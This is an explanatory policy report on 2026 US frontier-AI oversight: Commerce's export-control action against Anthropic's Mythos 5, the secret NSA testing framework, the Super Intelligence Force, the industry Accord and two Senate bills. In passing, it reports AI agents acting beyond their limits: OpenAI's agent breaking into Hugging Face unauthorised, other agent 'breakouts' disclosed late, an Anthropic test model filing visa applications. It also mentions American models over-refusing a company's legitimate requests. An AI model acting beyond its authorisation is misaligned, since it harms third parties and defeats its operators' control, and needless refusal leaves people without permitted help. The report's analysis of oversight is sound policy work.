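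Commerce did not disclose its security concern at the time. According to the senators, the later explanation was a narrow "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, also mentions a disagreement over whether adversaries could exploit the flaw. A developer can often fix a jailbreak by changing its filters, but any dangerous capability remains in the model's weights. Worldwide withdrawal seems a heavy response to a narrow jailbreak unless the capability behind it was alarming, and the public cannot judge whether it was.

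Commerce and Anthropic negotiated in private for the next 18 days. On 26 June a defined group of trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5, and on 30 June the department lifted the export controls on both models.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on the same day that Mythos 5 partly returned. The company had planned a general launch but, at the government's request, began with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes the partners as vetted by the government, which suggests a stronger official role than OpenAI's own wording does. OpenAI said it did not think such a process should become the long-term default, but considered it the best way to reach wider release. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given the company the "green light" for a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress'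 *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

The cases differ legally. Commerce gave Anthropic an order after the model was already on sale. OpenAI agreed to a request before launch, though it had just seen the order against Anthropic.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

Adam Conner, who heads technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, thinks the administration has created a licensing system without admitting it. Conner (2026) calls this "de facto" licensing in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal site Lawfare. In an article for the think tank, he argues that no single step creates a licensing regime, but that the president now determines which standards a model must meet, who may have it early and when the company may release it. He also argues that the export controls on Anthropic act as an implicit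 threat to any developer that declines to cooperate.

People with quite different politics agree. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) repeated a prediction from early June that the voluntary scheme would become mandatory preapproval, and said both June episodes confirmed it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, expected something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration's rules, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*.

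The administration answers critics mainly by pointing to the order itself, which states that the framework is voluntary and is not a licensing requirement. More broadly, the administration holds that AI needs little regulation, though Axios' *AI+ Government* found it intervening in individual companies' affairs without clear rules. Some of the president's advisers share the critics' worry about delay. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported that in June David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the White House on AI, was warning that overzealous testing could slow deployment.

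Conner calls the June directive a stark contradiction of the order's licensing clause, but the clause's wording does not support so strong a claim. The clause covers only what section 3 itself authorises, and Commerce acted under export-control powers that exist independently of the order. A later provision preserves every authority that agencies already hold by law, so the administration has probably not broken the clause. Under another provision, the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company could not sue under the clause.

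Just Security, a forum on national security law, argued that courts would quickly block mandatory licensing imposed without a statute. This may be why the government has applied pressure through export controls and requests. If a company agrees to a request, there is no order for a court to strike down.

"Licensing" is a largely fair description of the result for the biggest American developers, because one of them lost two products overnight and another waited for approval. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted its next powerful model, Astra, for review. Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House task force, has said the administration would probably use export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate", according to the Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*. Smaller developers, and those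 the government has not briefed, have much less reason to feel bound, so the term fits them less well.

The arrangement gives companies less protection than a licence would, because a licence applicant normally knows the criteria and can appeal against a refusal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the June system the worst version of licensing, arbitrary and imposed after the fact, but noted that Anthropic itself believes the government should be able to block unsafe releases. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but worries that the president could secretly use the same power to favour a friendly company or punish an opponent. That worry has some basis, because the administration was already in a separate legal fight with Anthropic over the military's use of its models.

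### The secret framework

*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the departments finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline, but the White House would not disclose its contents or who had seen it. On 4 August officials briefed a handful of technology companies and told them that the administration would not publish the framework. People in the industry told Semafor they feared that companies that were not briefed would stay away from the reviews because they knew too little about them. The scheme depends on companies choosing to join, so the secrecy works against the government's purpose.

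Neither the government nor a developer has to publish the results of a review, or even say that one took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

The advocacy group Protect Democracy requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to federal records, and sued on 1 September. It also wants the names of the participating companies and the legal basis for the reviews, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). Its *Complaint* (2026) names four defendants, including the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that administers export controls.

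The government soon handed over 132 pages with nearly everything of substance blacked out. According to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026), the pages showed little except that Michael Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions. The two sides reached an agreement later in September, but in early November the Office of the National Cyber Director still declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

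Some of the secrecy is easy to defend, since developers could train their models on any tasks the NSA published. An opinion piece in Homeland Security News Wire, *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, argues that certain details should stay classified but that the definition of a covered model and the criteria for judging one need not be. Drug and car regulators publish their criteria and keep records that courts and outside experts can eventually examine, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*. The NSA could likewise keep its test questions secret and still disclose what kinds of skill it tests and how a company can contest a finding.

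The senators' letter asked for roughly this. Mark Warner, Kirsten Gillibrand, Chris Coons, Mark Kelly and Adam Schiff sent it on 4 August to three cabinet secretaries and three White House officials, and requested an unclassified reply within 30 days. Their nine questions covered these points, among others:

- the standards for restricting a model, and the legal authority for doing so
- which agencies evaluate risk and make the decisions, including the roles of CAISI and the NSA
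- whether independent experts can take part in the benchmarking
- how a company can submit evidence, fix a problem or appeal
- how officials tell an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable capability
- whether the restrictions push customers towards Chinese models

The senators had some evidence for the last concern. They wrote that the share price of one Chinese AI lab roughly doubled after the June suspension. They also reported that the company that OpenAI's agent broke into in July had to use a Chinese model to investigate, because American models refused too many of its requests. All nine questions concern models that companies develop and sell. None covers whether a government agency's own use of a frontier model would go through the same review.

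In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposed changes that would leave the order in place. Its main objection is that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. Under the proposal, the Defense Department would designate some of its federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as third-party assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and skilled staff, and they do not depend on AI developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would consult the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria for trusted partners, so that a hospital or a bank could find out whether it qualifies for early access.

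Outside assessment could begin quickly under this plan because the centres already hold Pentagon contracts and Congress would not have to create a new body. A centre that works for the Defense Department can judge OpenAI or Anthropic rigorously, but its contracts would make it less independent in judging whether the department's own AI was safe.

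## What does the White House Super Intelligence Force do, and whom does it cover?

The Super Intelligence Force coordinates federal AI policy, follows up on the Accord with the companies that signed it, and must advise the president on what role the government should play in regulating AI. Its work so far concerns AI developers and operators of critical infrastructure. The Director of National Intelligence and a senior Pentagon official help lead it, but no public order, charter text or statement directs it to review the AI that their agencies use.

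### How Trump set it up

The executive order of 29 September 2026 did not create the Force, though press coverage often links the two. The order's full text, in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, deals only with the switch to the term "super intelligence". It gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition. Until one is adopted, the new term means what "artificial intelligence" already means in federal law. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What’s In A Name?* (2026), found that the order imposes no duties on private parties and sets no penalties. The firm added that a new definition could matter later because many laws rely on the current one, which only Congress can change.

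The Force began with a post by Trump on Truth Social on 4 October. He tasked it with coordinating the federal effort to keep the United States ahead in AI. It would also manage the government's dealings with consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, according to Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI*. Its leaders report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. El Cronista noted that the post set no timetable and did not explain the group's authority.

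The charter, which the Force adopted at its first official meeting on 15 October, filled some of these gaps. What the public knows of its contents comes mainly from press reports. Hindustan Times reported that it makes Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, the chair and names three vice chairs:

- Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection and competition agency
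- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering and its chief technology officer
- Scott Kupor, who directs the Office of Personnel Management, the agency that manages the federal workforce

The force's members include Vice President JD Vance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026). David Sacks and former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice take part from outside the government. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, holds none of the four leadership posts.

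The Force has 120 days to report, a figure newspapers were already giving before Trump's post. Gold, who saw the group's own announcement first, wrote that the period began when the charter was adopted. Counting from 15 October, the report is due on 12 February 2027. It would be due on 1 February if the period had begun with Trump's post.

According to the reported charter, the report must cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from excessive regulation. The Force will look at risks in finance, energy, transport, agriculture and emergency services, and at biosecurity and the water supply. It will also consider whether the law should require AI developers to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to get round safeguards. The Force cannot impose this requirement itself, so a recommendation in favour would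 need Congress or an agency with suitable powers to act on it.

### Who does what

At its first meeting the Force commissioned a risk report from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel that advises the president. The report will cover three areas:

- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure
- biosecurity and dual-use applications, meaning those with both peaceful and harmful uses
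- "model control and accountability"

This is broader than the cyber testing under Executive Order 14409, but the advisers will study risks in general rather than test particular models. They would need to finish well before 12 February for the Force to make much use of their work.

Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and Clayton run a working group on the Accord. A separate committee will coordinate law enforcement and consumer protection among the Justice Department, the FTC and other agencies. The White House account of the meeting, quoted in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*, mentions no discussion of new laws or rules.

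Michael has the most concrete assignment, which is to build a system through which AI developers warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The companies' late disclosures over the summer explain the interest. After OpenAI's agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI and other developers disclosed a series of further breakouts, often weeks or months after they happened. CNA reported in November that in some cases the companies came forward only after independent researchers had found the incident.

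According to Stan, the Force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. In the week of the Force's first meeting, its four leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility", but did not say what they would do in response.

A reporting system also needs a definition of what to report, and CAISI, the NSA and CISA supplied one the day after the meeting in their ten voluntary practices for AI agents. National Law Review explains that a "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that break its operator's limits. A near miss is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident. Unlike an ordinary cyber incident, in which a computer system is the target, a control incident is caused by the AI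 system itself.

The agencies treat an action as "instructed" even if the instruction came from an attacker, so if an agent obeys a command that a criminal hid in a web page, the action falls outside the main definition. The Hugging Face attack seems to meet that definition, because by public accounts the agent acted without human authorisation. Developers may voluntarily report control incidents to CAISI and to the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. It is unclear whether Michael's system will use this channel or add another.

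On 12 November Michael told the Force about progress on national standards for developers' incident reports. The members also discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and other infrastructure operators to disclose attacks and weaknesses without fear of legal consequences. Part of the legal protection for these companies depends on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields them from claims of illegal surveillance when they monitor their networks for threats. The law was due to expire in December, and the Force cannot extend it.

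The Justice Department has a parallel task force of its own. A department memorandum of 13 October created it, and the department announced it on 5 November. National Law Review lists six functions:

- organising the department's criminal and civil enforcement involving AI
- preventing its offices from working at cross purposes on the same matter
- recommending enforcement priorities
- acting as the department's main contact with the Super Intelligence Force
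- taking over the work of an AI task force that the department announced in January, and coordinating its civil lawsuits over AI
- writing guidance on prosecutions and on companies' compliance measures, and advising on legislation

The associate attorney general and an associate deputy attorney general lead the task force, whose members include the FBI and the Justice Department's National Security Division. When the task force asks, prosecutors should notify it before opening an AI investigation or seeking charges. This could slow cases, though the memorandum does not appear to require separate approval.

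Unlike the Super Intelligence Force, the Justice Department can take people to court. But the memorandum directs the department's task force at misuse of AI by foreign states, international criminal groups, and people or companies that break the law. The memorandum does not mention checking how federal agencies use AI.

### What the companies promised

The Accord is a one-page document, formally the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump signed it with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the signatories. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text, which commits each company to four layers of control:

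1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
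4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the process and receives the auditors' reports.

The outside auditor judges whether the company's controls do what the company meant them to do, not whether a model is safe enough to release. A company with undemanding controls could therefore pass easily. Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that the Accord does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or specify a common testing method, so two companies could pass quite different audits.

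The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, which could narrow those differences. But cooperation among competitors carries a legal risk. Plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits accusing AI companies of coordinating to slow development, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

The Accord had no timetable until 3 December, when members of the Force met representatives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX. CNA (2026) quoted the dates from a White House statement.

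| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
| --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The timetable leaves at most a month or so between hiring a new auditor and the board's review, and the minimum standards may not arrive until the day of that review. A company that starts from nothing could show its board that it has a team, an auditor and a set of rules, but it would have little evidence that they work. The timing does suit the Force, which will know before its own report is due whether the companies have taken these steps.

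### If a company misses a deadline

The White House has announced no penalty for missing any of these dates. The Accord is voluntary and seems to have no legal force, though Trump has called it "morally binding". A company that hires its auditor in March would face bad publicity and perhaps a complaint from Clayton's working group.

The Accord could still have indirect consequences. Arnold & Porter argue that voluntary commitments can gradually shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed. If a model caused harm, an injured party might cite the missing audit as evidence of carelessness. A firm that falsely advertised compliance with the Accord would also risk FTC action for misleading consumers. Some state laws have firmer requirements, such as Illinois's safety audits.

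The administration can also apply pressure less formally, such as through the export controls that Michael has said it would probably use again. But nobody in the administration has publicly tied them to the Accord's deadlines, and withdrawing a model because a board committee met late would be hard to justify.

### Self-regulation and its critics

The administration argues that a light touch is the best way to make AI safer without slowing it down, and that more regulation would hold the United States back in competing with China. Trump told reporters he was seeing "tremendous self-policing", according to WSVN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026). The voluntary approach has at least been quick. The White House had signatures in September and dates in early December, while Congress has yet to pass a law on frontier models.

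Clayton, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, makes a more developed argument based on financial regulation. He has pointed out that the commission and the Federal Reserve worked out risk models with the industry, and he expects AI governance to emerge from similar discussions. It makes sense to involve developers, because they know far more about their models than officials do. But the comparison leaves out that a bank's supervisor can inspect its books and punish it. The Force has no comparable power over an AI company.

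Democratic critics want duties that companies cannot drop and a later president cannot simply cancel. Representative Lori Trahan's complaint that the Force lacks congressional authorisation partly reflects this concern. Representative Josh Gottheimer questioned whether it would produce concrete protections or be a public relations exercise. Senator Mark Warner was still pressing for his own bill, which includes daily fines, two days after the Accord was signed.

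Experience supports the critics on incident reporting. President Biden obtained voluntary safety commitments from a similar group of companies in 2023, as Crowell & Moring note, but developers still took weeks or months to disclose some of this summer's breakouts. Self-policing is least reliable when a company must report something embarrassing that nobody else knows about. An outside auditor might help, but only if it can see the relevant logs and report to someone other than the company. The Accord's text provides for reports to the board but does not mention reports to the government.

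The Force could still recommend legislation. The Accord says it may make sense to turn the four layers into law "over time", and the charter reportedly raises the question of mandatory incident reports. Some industry leaders have asked for federal regulation. But Trump, who will receive the Force's report, has ruled it out.

### Whether it can look inside the government

The Force's leadership might suggest some authority over military and intelligence AI. Clayton heads the intelligence agencies. Michael is in charge of keeping the Pentagon at the forefront of technology, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. His superior, Hegseth, is also a member. Together they could probably learn a lot about the government's most sensitive uses of frontier models.

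None of the Force's published instructions tells them to do so. The September order changes the words agencies use, but not their AI systems. Trump's post concerns American leadership in AI and relations with outside groups. The reported charter lists the Pentagon, Justice, Homeland Security and the FTC among the agencies with which the Force will coordinate recommendations on emerging threats. The public accounts of the October, November and December meetings concern developers, infrastructure operators and the Accord.

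Some of the language is broad enough to include government use of AI. A report on civil liberties could discuss surveillance by federal agencies, and a study of "model control and accountability" could ask how a military command supervises its AI agents. The Force also plans to consult civil liberties advocates, who may well raise both subjects. But the Force or the president's advisers would decide whether to cover them, and a report would not give anyone the right to inspect a classified system.

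The Accord applies to government AI only through the companies that supply it. Its first layer covers monitoring during deployment and makes no exception for government customers, but a developer may see little of a model installed on a closed military network. The company's auditor might report that the company's controls stop at the edge of that network, but the Accord gives neither the company nor the auditor a right to go past it. Trump's signature does not change this, because the four commitments apply to the companies.

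Incident reporting has the same gap, because Michael's system is for AI developers. If an agent on a classified network took actions nobody had told it to take, the developer might never hear of it, and no published rule requires the command or intelligence agency to tell the Force. The October practices can also apply to organisations that deploy agents, so an agency could follow them voluntarily.

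Civilian agencies are in a similar position. On the day of the Accord, Trump also ordered an overhaul of America.gov that will let people use an AI chatbot to reach federal services. The order excludes Defense Department services and the intelligence agencies, and the programme has its own rule against retaining data, according to Crowell & Moring. The chatbot could affect many people, but public descriptions of the Force's work don't mention any role in checking whether its answers are right.

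Trump could add such reviews to the Force's work without going to Congress. Hegseth could also order a review of military AI under his existing authority as Defense Secretary, although the department would then be reviewing itself.

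## What would the two boards proposed in the Senate do?

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, proposed two AI boards in 2026. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Board, from a July bill, would decide which capabilities make a model dangerous enough that its developer must give it to the NSA before selling it. The AI Safety Board, from a September bill, would write standards that developers have to meet.

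The bills' titles make the boards easy to confuse. The Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act (S. 5061) would create the Risk Board, and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act would create the Safety Board. The Republican objection on the Senate floor in September stopped the Safety Board bill, not S. 5061, which includes the daily fines.

### Who would sit on the Risk Board

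The Commerce Secretary would have 90 days after enactment to set up the Risk Board inside NIST. Under the U.S. Senate text of S. 5061, each of these officials would choose one or more members:

- the director of NIST
- the Commerce Secretary
- the director of CISA
- the director of the NSA
- the Treasury Secretary

The NSA is the only defence or intelligence agency with a guaranteed seat. The CIA, the rest of the Pentagon and the Energy Department have no guaranteed seat, although one of the five officials could presumably choose somebody who works at one of them. The Director of National Intelligence would not choose any members but would have to make sure the board gets relevant information on cyber threats, including classified briefings.

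The Commerce Secretary would also appoint experts from outside government, including independent technical specialists, specialists with ties to AI developers, and people who design model evaluations. Warner surely meant these as separate categories, although the draft joins them with "and", which, read literally, would require each expert to both have and lack ties to a developer.

The Commerce Secretary could control the board. The Secretary would choose some of the government members and all the outside experts, and the director of NIST works for the Secretary. The bill puts no limit on the number of members, and the board would decide by a majority of those present and voting, so the Secretary could probably appoint enough people to get a lenient or a strict threshold, whichever they wanted.

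Members could serve two terms of up to three years each and would elect a chair for a single two-year term. If a seat became vacant early, the chair would nominate a replacement from the same category "to the extent practicable", and the board would vote on the nominee. The NSA director would therefore choose the agency's first member but not necessarily that person's successor.

The Secretary would sponsor every member for a Top Secret clearance and, where appropriate, for access to "sensitive compartmented information", intelligence that even cleared people need special approval to see. Within 60 days of a member's appointment, the Secretary would also decide whether to bar the member from classified material. A member who is barred or fails to get a clearance would lose the seat. The bill gives no criteria for barring members, so it seems to let the Secretary remove even a member the NSA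 or the Treasury selected.

Even if members had clearances, each agency could still refuse them any particular piece of classified information, including information they needed. The bill also does not require the NSA to give the board its test results, so the board might never learn how well its decisions about which capabilities are dangerous had worked.

The board would have to meet within 120 days of enactment and adopt bylaws on its quorum, voting and timetable. Unlike the Homeland Security board of 2024, it would follow the Federal Advisory Committee Act, with public notice of meetings and written minutes. The Secretary could close a session that involves classified information, threat information, sensitive software flaws, trade secrets or anything else exempt from public disclosure. Much of the work on thresholds would probably involve such information.

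Members would have to disclose their relevant financial ties and jobs, and stay out of votes that would "directly and materially" benefit them or their employers. This would clearly stop an OpenAI employee from voting on a contract for OpenAI. It is less clear whether the same employee could vote on a threshold that affects every leading developer.

### Deciding which models count

S. 5061 defines a frontier model as one that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit high levels of performance" at tasks posing a serious risk. A system that combines several models can also qualify. The board's main duty is to develop technical evaluations to determine which capabilities, or combinations of them, count as a high level of performance.

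For example, the board might decide that a model counts as a frontier model if it completes a simulated attack such as The Last Ones in at least half its attempts. The two best models in earlier tests, which succeeded six and seven times out of ten, would qualify. Kimi K3, which succeeded once, would not, unless it qualified through some other skill.

The words "could be modified" make the definition harder to apply. A model that fails a test can pass it with better tools or some retraining, so the board would have to decide how much effort to assume. The definition might cover a moderate number of models if the board assumed a week of retraining by a competent team, but it could cover almost any large model if the board assumed unlimited time and money.

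The board would also reassess its evaluations periodically, at intervals it chooses. That is sensible because a hacking score that was remarkable last year may be ordinary today. But a developer could start training a model that the law doesn't cover and find that it is covered by the time training ends. For this reason, the law firm King & Spalding advises companies in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) to treat technical assessment, legal classification and contact with the government as a continuing process.

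The board's other task would be to develop best practices for developers, who would not be fined for ignoring them. The practices would cover the format of model cards (documents in which developers describe a model's technical details), cybersecurity, risks from employees with access to models, and how much to spend on safety research.

### One model's path through the July bill

A developer that wanted to sell a new model would first have to work out whether the law covered it. That could be difficult in the first months after enactment. NIST would have to open its registry of frontier models by day 90, but the board would not have to meet until day 120 and would have no fixed deadline for its evaluations. Until the board finished them, developers would have to interpret "high levels of performance" themselves. A developer that disagreed with NIST could contest the need to register.

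By 8 February, 21 days before the launch, the developer would have to give the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center access to the model, including its weights and the files and software needed to run it. This is more access than many evaluators get. The NSA could retrain the model to test what it might do after further training. But the agency would also hold a copy of a model that foreign intelligence services badly want to steal, and the bill contains little about how the agency must protect it.

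The developer would have to register the model with NIST before launching it. NIST's rules would let the developer attest that it had submitted the model for testing. The registry would list publicly available frontier models, so customers could at least check whether a product had been through the process. The bill sets no fine for failing to register.

Testing would take place at the NSA in a secure environment called a research test-bed. The agency would have to let operators of critical infrastructure use it to see how an unreleased model affects their systems. Their software suppliers could also use it, as could other federal agencies that covered the cost. Qualified independent researchers would have access, subject to limits on publication.

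Senator Mark Warner's office called this "a mandatory secure testing environment" in *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026). The bill requires the developer to deliver the model but, as King & Spalding point out, does not make release depend on the NSA finishing its tests or say what happens if 21 days are not enough. It also lacks a procedure for disputes over the results and does not explain how companies would take part in a classified review.

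Shortages of money and equipment could also cause delays. The NSA would have to make as much use as it can of resources provided under section 5.2 of President Biden's AI order, but these may be hard to find because President Trump revoked the order about 18 months before Warner introduced the bill.

After testing, the NSA would share guidance with the developer about threats to the model's security and ways that foreign actors could use the model to attack critical infrastructure, design weapons or extend their surveillance. The developer could then fix the problems, fix some of them, or launch the model unchanged on 1 March. King & Spalding call this "a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime".

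Advice is useful even if a developer may ignore it. A company that learns of a serious weakness has commercial reasons to fix it, and would have trouble justifying a decision to go ahead anyway if an attack followed. But the NSA would decide which guidance is "relevant", and its interests may differ from the developer's. It spies on foreign networks as well as protecting American ones, and a way around a model's safeguards could be useful against foreign users of the same model.

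The government already handles such conflicts over ordinary software through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which agencies weigh whether to tell a manufacturer about a flaw or keep it secret for their own use. S. 5061 would give the participating agencies 90 days to evaluate whether that process can handle flaws in AI systems. If these agencies, which benefit from secrecy, found that it could not and that the flaws deserved such a review, they would have to set up a new process within 30 days.

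The list of subjects for the NSA's guidance also does not clearly cover what Warner has said he fears. In September he told Reuters that swarms of AI agents might "jump the fence" and take over a banking system, a water system or a hospital. If an agent did this without instructions, no foreign actor would be using the model. The board could count this behaviour as a dangerous capability, and the NSA could test for it, but the bill does not clearly require the agency to advise a developer about it.

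### What a violation would cost

Suppose the same developer launches on 1 March without giving the NSA anything. The director of NIST would notify the Attorney General of the violation. Before starting an enforcement action, the Attorney General would have to warn the company and give it seven calendar days to comply. If the warning goes out on 11 March, the company has until 18 March.

To comply, the company would have to withdraw the model from sale and give the NSA access. If it did both by 18 March, it would apparently pay nothing, despite having sold the model for more than two weeks. A company could therefore launch without the review, wait for the warning and lose only some sales. If it had published the model's weights, withdrawing the model would achieve very little.

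If the company held out and withdrew the model at the end of 30 March, it would have been on sale for 30 days:

30 days × $100,000 = at least $3 million

A company might argue that the fine should start only on 19 March, after the seven-day grace period, which would reduce the minimum to $1.2 million. The wording favours the larger figure, because it counts each day the model is available without the NSA's guidance. Under the same wording, a company that delivers its model late but keeps selling it could go on accumulating fines after delivery, until the NSA issues guidance.

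A full year of violation would cost at least $36.5 million, less than 4% of the $1 billion in AI spending that helps bring a developer under the FRONTIER Act's reporting duties. A wealthy company might accept that fine to launch early. But the bill sets no maximum, so the fine could be much larger.

### From voluntary to compulsory reports

S. 5061 would keep AI incident reporting voluntary. Within a year, NIST and CISA would create a way for companies, public bodies, civil society groups and researchers to report safety and security incidents confidentially. NIST would consult the developer, remove the names of those affected unless they agreed to be named, and publish suitable cases in a database. Warner's office compared the arrangement to aviation safety reporting.

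Confidential reports can reveal mistakes that people would otherwise hide, but they depend on companies being willing to make them. The late disclosures of summer 2026 gave little reason to expect AI developers to do so. Warner's September bill instead sets deadlines for reporting.

The July bill had made little progress by then. The American Institute of Physics tracker *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* listed no co-sponsors and no action after the bill's introduction. PolicySoup's *S. 5061 (119th) Legislative Design* records the bill's referral to the Senate Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs.

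### The AI Safety Board

Warner introduced the September bill with two other Democrats, Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Andy Kim of New Jersey, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that the bill would put an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and let it set enforceable technical standards and security controls for AI developers.

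Frontier developers would have to adopt safety plans and give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release, 24 days earlier than S. 5061 requires. The extra time would let testers try more attacks and check a developer's fixes, but it would also delay the product, which matters to companies that release a new model every few months.

Developers would have 30 days to report a safety or security incident, or 72 hours if it posed an imminent threat to national security. If an agent escaped its test environment on 1 June, a report would ordinarily be due by 1 July, assuming the period runs from the incident itself. If it ran from when the company noticed, a developer with poor monitoring could report months after the incident and still comply, so the starting point could matter more than whether the limit is 30 days or 20.

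Roll Call's summary leaves out who would sit on the board, the penalties for violations and whether the board could forbid a release. Binding standards could have the same effect as a power to forbid releases, depending on what they require. If a standard required models to refuse to help with biological weapons, selling one that did help would break the law. A standard that only required developers to keep their weights on secure servers would not stop them from selling a dangerous model.

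| | Risk Board (S. 5061, July) | Safety Board (September bill) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Location | NIST, within the Commerce Department | Commerce Department |
| Early access | NSA receives the weights 21 days before sale | Board receives access 45 days before release |
| Who tests | The NSA and other users of its test-bed | Presumably the board or testers working for it |
| Who sets the standard | The board decides which models count, but nobody sets a pass mark | The board, through binding standards |
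| Incident reports | Voluntary | Within 30 days, or 72 hours for an imminent national security threat |
| Who can stop a release | Nobody, once the developer has given the NSA access | Perhaps the board, if its standards cover the model's behaviour |

Under the July bill, a board with outside members would set the threshold, and the NSA, which has the classified information and hacking expertise, would examine the models. This partly addresses the Federation of American Scientists' complaint that the NSA director both sets and applies the threshold under the president's order. But neither the board nor the NSA could require a developer to change anything.

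The September bill would give its board much more authority over developers than the other bill would, and would place that authority in one department. To use it well, the board would need people who can test a model for chemical, biological and cyber risks in 45 days, sometimes for several companies at once. CAISI, the obvious source of such people, has a small budget. Both bills concern what developers do before they sell or release a model, and how far either would apply to the government's own AI depends on the bills' definitions.

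### The objection of 29 September

On 29 September, the day six companies signed the Accord at the White House, Warner tried to pass the September bill, which did not yet have a number. He asked for unanimous consent, a procedure that Belmore notes fails if any senator objects, and Cruz objected.

According to Roll Call, Cruz said he shared the concerns behind the safety warnings but thought the bill would give the board and the Commerce Department too much authority. He wanted a role for "independent judges" and said federal standards must deal with the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws". He also described AI as an economic and ideological race with China and warned against legislating "hastily or in a closed manner".

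Warner argued that the request was simple and the bill as "pared down as possible". He said he had not met a member of either party who thought Congress didn't need to act, and that mistakes on safety could undo its work on jobs, liability and national security. Roll Call's account does not show which of these remarks came after Cruz's objection. Schatz asked whether companies heading for the largest share offerings in history would regulate themselves if doing so hurt their share price. Kim called the bill one part of a comprehensive approach.

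Cruz had a fair point about haste, because under unanimous consent the Senate would have passed a bill with binding rules for a major industry without a recorded vote or an amendment. His complaint about a closed process is weaker, because he was negotiating his own alternative in private with the Republican leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Much of what the public knew about their draft came from an unnamed aide and lobbyists.

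Those talks help explain what Cruz meant by judges. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) described a proposal to involve federal courts when the government wants to block a model it considers unsafe, and to let companies challenge the decision there. The same part of the draft would have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks. On both subjects, therefore, Cruz's objections to Warner's bill closely matched the bill he was helping to write.

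The Commerce Department's action against Anthropic in June, which it did not initially explain, gives some support to his worry about the department. Warner had also criticised the action in his August letter. The two men differ on the remedy. Standards written in advance would tell a company what it has to do and make an arbitrary order easier to recognise. A judge could decide whether officials had applied them honestly, but would need a quick way to understand technical and probably classified evidence. A bill could include both standards and court review, and nothing in Roll Call's account suggests that Warner had ruled out a role for the courts.

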